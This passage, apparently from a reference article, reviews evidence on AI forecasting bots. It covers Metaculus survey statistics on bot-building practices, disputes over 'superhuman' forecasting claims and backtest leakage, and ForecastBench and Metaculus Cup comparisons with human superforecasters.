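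The table compares practices across the three surveys. Here r is the correlation between a practice and a bot's score, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Practice | Q2 2025 | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several forecasts | 1,799 points higher | 86% of winners did it | r = −0.19 |
| Manual review of the bot's output | 1,041 points higher | 66% of winners did it | r = 0.00 |
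| More research sources | – | r = 0.42 | r = 0.19 |
| More model calls per question | r = 0.40 | Winners about 28, others 7 | r = 0.20 |
| More development time | r = 0.20 | r = 0.08 | r = 0.32 |
| Checking similar questions or markets | – | 34% of winners, 0% of others | r = 0.34 |
| Capping extreme forecasts | – | r = 0.48 among winners | r = −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates | – | r = 0.38 among winners | r = 0.02 |

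Most of the promising results from 2025 shrank or disappeared in spring 2026. The clearest case is capping, which means never forecasting above, say, 97% or below 3%, to limit the damage from a confident mistake. In fall 2025, capping separated the top winners from the other winners better than any other practice did (p = 0.005). In spring, it had no relationship with the score. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because the fall figure covers only prize winners, but a strong general effect should have shown up in both.

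In the second quarter of 2025, bot makers who combined forecasts scored 1,799 points more over the season than those who didn't (95% interval 1,017 to 2,582), or about five points more per question. By spring 2026 the correlation was slightly negative but not significant, probably because combining had become so common that too few bots went without it for a fair comparison. In one respondent's own test, however, five combined runs of the small model o4-mini easily beat a single run of o1, the model behind the previous season's winning bot.

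Support for manual review was weak even in the 2025 survey, where its interval ran from −223 to 2,305 points. Testing a bot on custom questions had the largest effect in that survey, 2,216 points, but Metaculus later learned that respondents had understood the item in different ways.

None of the 33 features in the spring survey was statistically significant once Metaculus had adjusted for the number of tests. Before that adjustment, four features had p-values below 0.05, compared with the one or two expected by chance: using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (r = 0.42), checking similar questions or markets, scraping web pages, and development time. The samples were too small to detect modest effects reliably. With 42 bots, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant even as a single test.

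Another problem is that few losing bot makers answered the surveys. If 86% of winners combine forecasts, that is little evidence that combining helps unless losers do it less. Even a correlation wouldn't show that a practice caused the higher score, because makers who switched to GPT-5.4 as soon as they could were probably also more attentive to everything else.

The different kinds of evidence are most consistent about research. In spring, bots did somewhat better if they scraped web pages (r = 0.33) or used OpenAI's web search (0.27), and somewhat worse if their makers had concentrated on reasoning rather than research. Each of these results is weak, but makers' own accounts are consistent with them. One wrote after the second quarter of 2025 that getting a bot to reason well was no longer difficult, and that the main bottleneck was getting it all the necessary information. Another took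 several days to realise that the bot should read the web pages linked in the question, and called this a major disadvantage. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring 2026, takes screenshots of the pages that will decide a question and has a model read them. A bot that does this can gain an advantage even if all the news-search services are about equally good.

Makers also adjust the probabilities their models produce. Platt scaling, for example, fits a curve to a bot's past forecasts and their results, then uses it to correct new forecasts. Applied to forecasts from the first half of 2025, it lowered the Brier score on yes/no questions by 0.016, a small but statistically significant improvement. Pushing every forecast further from 50% without such a fit looks riskier. Bots that did so in spring 2026 tended to score worse (r = −0.30), although the correlation was not statistically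 significant.

Ordinary software errors can lose a bot more points than any of these refinements gain. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, traced a loss of 80 points on one question to a mistake with units, and estimated that the bot lost about 150 points by missing ten questions.

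## Open contests, other benchmarks and the debate over superhuman forecasting

### The claim of September 2024

In September 2024, while Metaculus was running its first bot tournament, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot named FiveThirtyNine. The bot searched for news, listed reasons for and against an event, and had GPT-4o turn them into a probability. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. It was 87.7% accurate and the Metaculus crowd 87.0%, a difference of about one question. They called the bot superhuman because crowds of experienced forecasters usually beat individuals.

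A test on past questions, or backtest, works only if the bot has no access to the outcomes. Phan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's training data ending in October 2023 and limited the bot to articles published before a certain date. Critics found problems with both safeguards. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) that the model seemed to have information about an earthquake in November 2023. It also had information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House in late October, the subject of one of the Metaculus questions. Search engines also often misdate web pages, so the bot may have read later articles.

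Danny Halawi, a Berkeley researcher who had published a paper on AI forecasting, then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. This time the bot did clearly worse than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.195 against 0.141.

Other objections concerned the original statistics. *Is superhuman AI forecasting BS* criticized Phan and colleagues for using only 177 questions and giving almost no detail about how they chose them. The bot had a better Brier score than the crowd only after Platt scaling, which lowered its score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The crowd scored 0.0952 without such a correction. Some of the bot's answers also made little sense. When Alexander asked about Próspera, a charter city in Honduras, the bot gave a 35% chance that it would have 1,000 residents in 2027 and the same chance that it would have 100,000 in 2028.

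In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, examined four such papers. It disclosed that a simple superhuman bot would make much of the company's work obsolete. It concluded that bots could beat average and even experienced forecasters, but that probably none was close to the crowd or to a top-2% Metaculus forecaster. In that season's live tournament, the bot team finished 11.3 points behind the Pros, which supports the second conclusion.

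In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) later sorted the problems into two groups, leaked information and the difficulty of predicting real-world performance from a test. Metaculus's live questions and hidden forecasts largely prevent leaks. Sample size remains a problem, because each of Metaculus's first five Pro comparisons had fewer questions than even the 2024 backtest, which had 177.

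Better backtests have followed. AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for the median of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its makers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test, but it had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters. Metaculus considers the AIA Forecaster result the most careful backtest-based claim that AI matches superforecasters, but not a conclusive one.

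### Average people and the crowd

Much of the disagreement about "superhuman" forecasting is about whether bots have to beat the average person, the median of a crowd, a single top forecaster or a team of top forecasters. The claim that bots beat the average person has the most support, though it depends on what information the bot receives.

The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined the term "superforecaster". The benchmark's questions all have yes/no answers. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from data such as stock prices and Wikipedia statistics. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that the median public forecast had dropped from second to 22nd on the leaderboard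 in a year, as language models overtook it.

A year later, Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gave figures that look less favourable to language models without special tuning. On ForecastBench's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. These models scored just over 61, while ordinary people averaged 62.8.

Access to market prices probably explains most of the apparent conflict. GPT-4.5, the best model in the 2025 results, was given the current market price for each market question, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's own models with and without the price. On market questions, their median score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. A plain model without news or prices therefore forecasts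 these questions poorly, even though the same model may do well in a Metac Bot that gives it news.

There is less evidence on the second claim, that bots beat the crowd. In the first quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash copied 27 questions from Metaculus's main open contest into the bot tournament and closed them to bots before the Community Prediction became visible. The combined forecast of everyone in the open contest beat the bot team by 4.8 points. The sample was small and the scores were too irregular for a standard confidence interval, so the result is only weak evidence that the crowd was better.

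By May 2026, the best plain models on the FutureEval leaderboard were close to the Community Prediction but still well behind the Pros, so matching the crowd is a much easier standard.

### Single forecasters in the Metaculus Cup

The open contest is the Metaculus Cup, formerly called the Quarterly Cup. People and bots enter it on the same terms and can update their forecasts while a question is open. Metaculus ranks them by the sum of their peer scores.

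The table gives the most prominent AI result and the rank of one Metac Bot for each Cup with available figures. The last column compares that bot only with entrants who answered more than 75% of the questions.

| Cup | Leading AI result | Metac Bot among all entrants | Among regular entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | – | 25th of 617 (o1) | – |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic, 8th | 37th of 551 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 37th of 51 |
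| Fall 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 23rd of 539 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 33rd of 1,130 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 33rd of 54 |
| Summer 2026 | AI systems, 1st and 2nd | – | – |

Mantic and Preseen are forecasting startups. Booth's Guardian article *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (2025) reported Mantic's eighth place. *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026) described Mantic's fourth place as the highest an AI had reached in a major general forecasting tournament. The summer 2026 result, reported that September, was the first Cup win for an AI.

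The last two columns show how much better a bot can look when it is compared with all entrants rather than only the regular ones. In spring 2026 the Metac Bot finished in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of the regular ones. It ranked 33rd in both groups because everyone above it had answered most of the questions. Someone who answers only a few questions has little chance of reaching a high total, however good the forecasts are.

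Wilson and Bash had warned about this after the o1 bot came 25th in early 2025. Forecasters collect more points if they answer every question and update frequently, and a bot can do both automatically. The contest also had only 42 questions, and one of them moved the bot from 34th to 25th. That question asked what rank the better of Metaculus's two bots in the contest would reach. The bot predicted this much better than the crowd, which had expected it to do worse, even though the crowd's Community Prediction came third in the contest. Wilson and Bash considered this a further sign of luck and advised against treating the bot as equal to a 95th-percentile human on individual questions. Metaculus's GPT-4o bot, which could also answer and update automatically, came 547th.

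A bot that comes third overall is also third or better among the regular entrants, so low participation does not explain the top places. Luck is the bigger concern, because a Cup has only about 40 to 60 questions.

Repeated success is therefore more convincing than one high finish. Partway through the summer 2026 Cup, Alexander found that four of the spring top ten, two people and two bots, were in the top ten again. If all 54 regular entrants in spring had been equally skilled and had returned, chance would have produced about two repeats. Mantic's record is better evidence of skill, because luck alone is unlikely to explain it. Mantic came eighth and fourth in 2025, was in the top ten again in spring 2026, and was fifth on August 20, near the end of the summer Cup.

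The Cup results support the claim that the best bots can compete with very good individual forecasters, at least when frequent updating helps. They provide less evidence about whether a bot would forecast better than a human if each had to answer the same question only once.

### ForecastBench's superforecasters

In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. As with Metaculus's 2026 results, the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that the two sides are equal. By the time of Harford's column, the superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI 68.8.

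The human score comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. For each market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the squared error of the forecast. A negative result means the forecast was more accurate than the market price.

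Dominus calculated averages of −0.0173 for the superforecasters (interval −0.0354 to −0.0016) and −0.0220 for Cassi's system (interval −0.0403 to −0.0055). The intervals largely overlap, and the superforecasters' average is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

The adjustment could still be unfair if some kinds of questions make it easier to beat the market. Dominus found that some do, especially those where the market is close to 50%, but that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their score by only 0.0006. Differences in difficulty are a smaller problem than they first appear, at least for the market questions. The correction cannot show how today's superforecasters would do on today's questions.

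Comparing the published index across dates can also mislead. In April 2026 superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August Cassi's system led the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. Their index fell because ForecastBench recalculates the scale as new questions resolve.

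Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made two further objections in *Not So Fast*. The first was that AI systems may be copying the market prices they see. Dominus's analysis partly supports this. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. But the superforecasters had also seen market prices, so Cassi's system had no advantage over them in this respect.

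The second objection was that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while Good Judgment's own forecasters discuss questions in teams. ForecastBench takes the median of the superforecasters' separate forecasts, which is usually harder to beat than one superforecaster but probably easier to beat than a team that works together.

Metaculus's Pro comparison avoids most of these problems, because its Pros work as a group and make new forecasts for each season's questions. In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and cited the Pros' lead "by a large margin", but Metaculus had not yet published the much closer spring result. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment also pointed out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus Pros are not the company's certified Superforecasters, and neither benchmark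 shows which group forecasts better.

In its May 2026 review of 11 of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, Metaculus found that ForecastBench and FutureEval both showed AI improving but gave different dates for when it would catch up. A straight-line projection from ForecastBench gave November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028, compared with June 2027 from the FutureEval leaderboard. Metaculus attributed the difference partly to the questions, since ForecastBench has no numeric or multiple-choice ones and takes half its questions from data series. Language models may have an advantage on data-series questions because they can process a lot of data quickly. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in fall 2026, which would remove the two-year gap.

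### How observers read the evidence

Alexander made the best-known case for parity in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He extended the FutureEval trend to July, added nine months of progress for good scaffolding, and put the best bots at about 31 points and the Pros at 36. He suspected that this underestimated the bots, partly because some top superforecasters had told him they were no longer confident of beating them. He concluded that bots and humans were too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and humans slightly better elsewhere.

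He also gave examples from trading, including a founder's claim that a bot had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Such profits are weak evidence of better judgment. As Alexander noted, a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, more than a person has time for. Founders whose bots lost money are also less likely to talk about it.

By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. But in tests about a year earlier, AI had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Experts he spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

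Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who writes about the field, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), where he disclosed that he had been working with Preseen. He now thought that people often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long, and that a bot can do the analysis. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But he compared the tournament successes to "exhibition results" and thought they did not prove that bots were equal to human forecasters. He also wrote that bots are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that people would make.

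Wilson's conclusions have changed with his data. His analysis with Bash for the first quarter of 2025 was subtitled "Human Pros Crush Bots", but in his spring 2026 title he described the gap as "nearly gone". For summer 2026, he wrote that there was too little evidence to confirm that the Pros were really ahead. This is more cautious than Alexander's claim but compatible with it, because Alexander relies mainly on contests between individual entrants and on the median of separate superforecasters, and Wilson on a team of Pros who work together.

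People disagree more about whether bots will eventually beat such teams by a clear margin. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They think much of the remaining error is due to chance and that good forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy. Alexander has found no decisive argument against this, but expects a good indication within a year and a clear answer within two. A score near zero against the Pros fits both views. If the bots' score rises well above zero on geopolitical questions and stays there for several seasons, Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction will have been wrong, because the Pros are almost exactly the kind of team they described.
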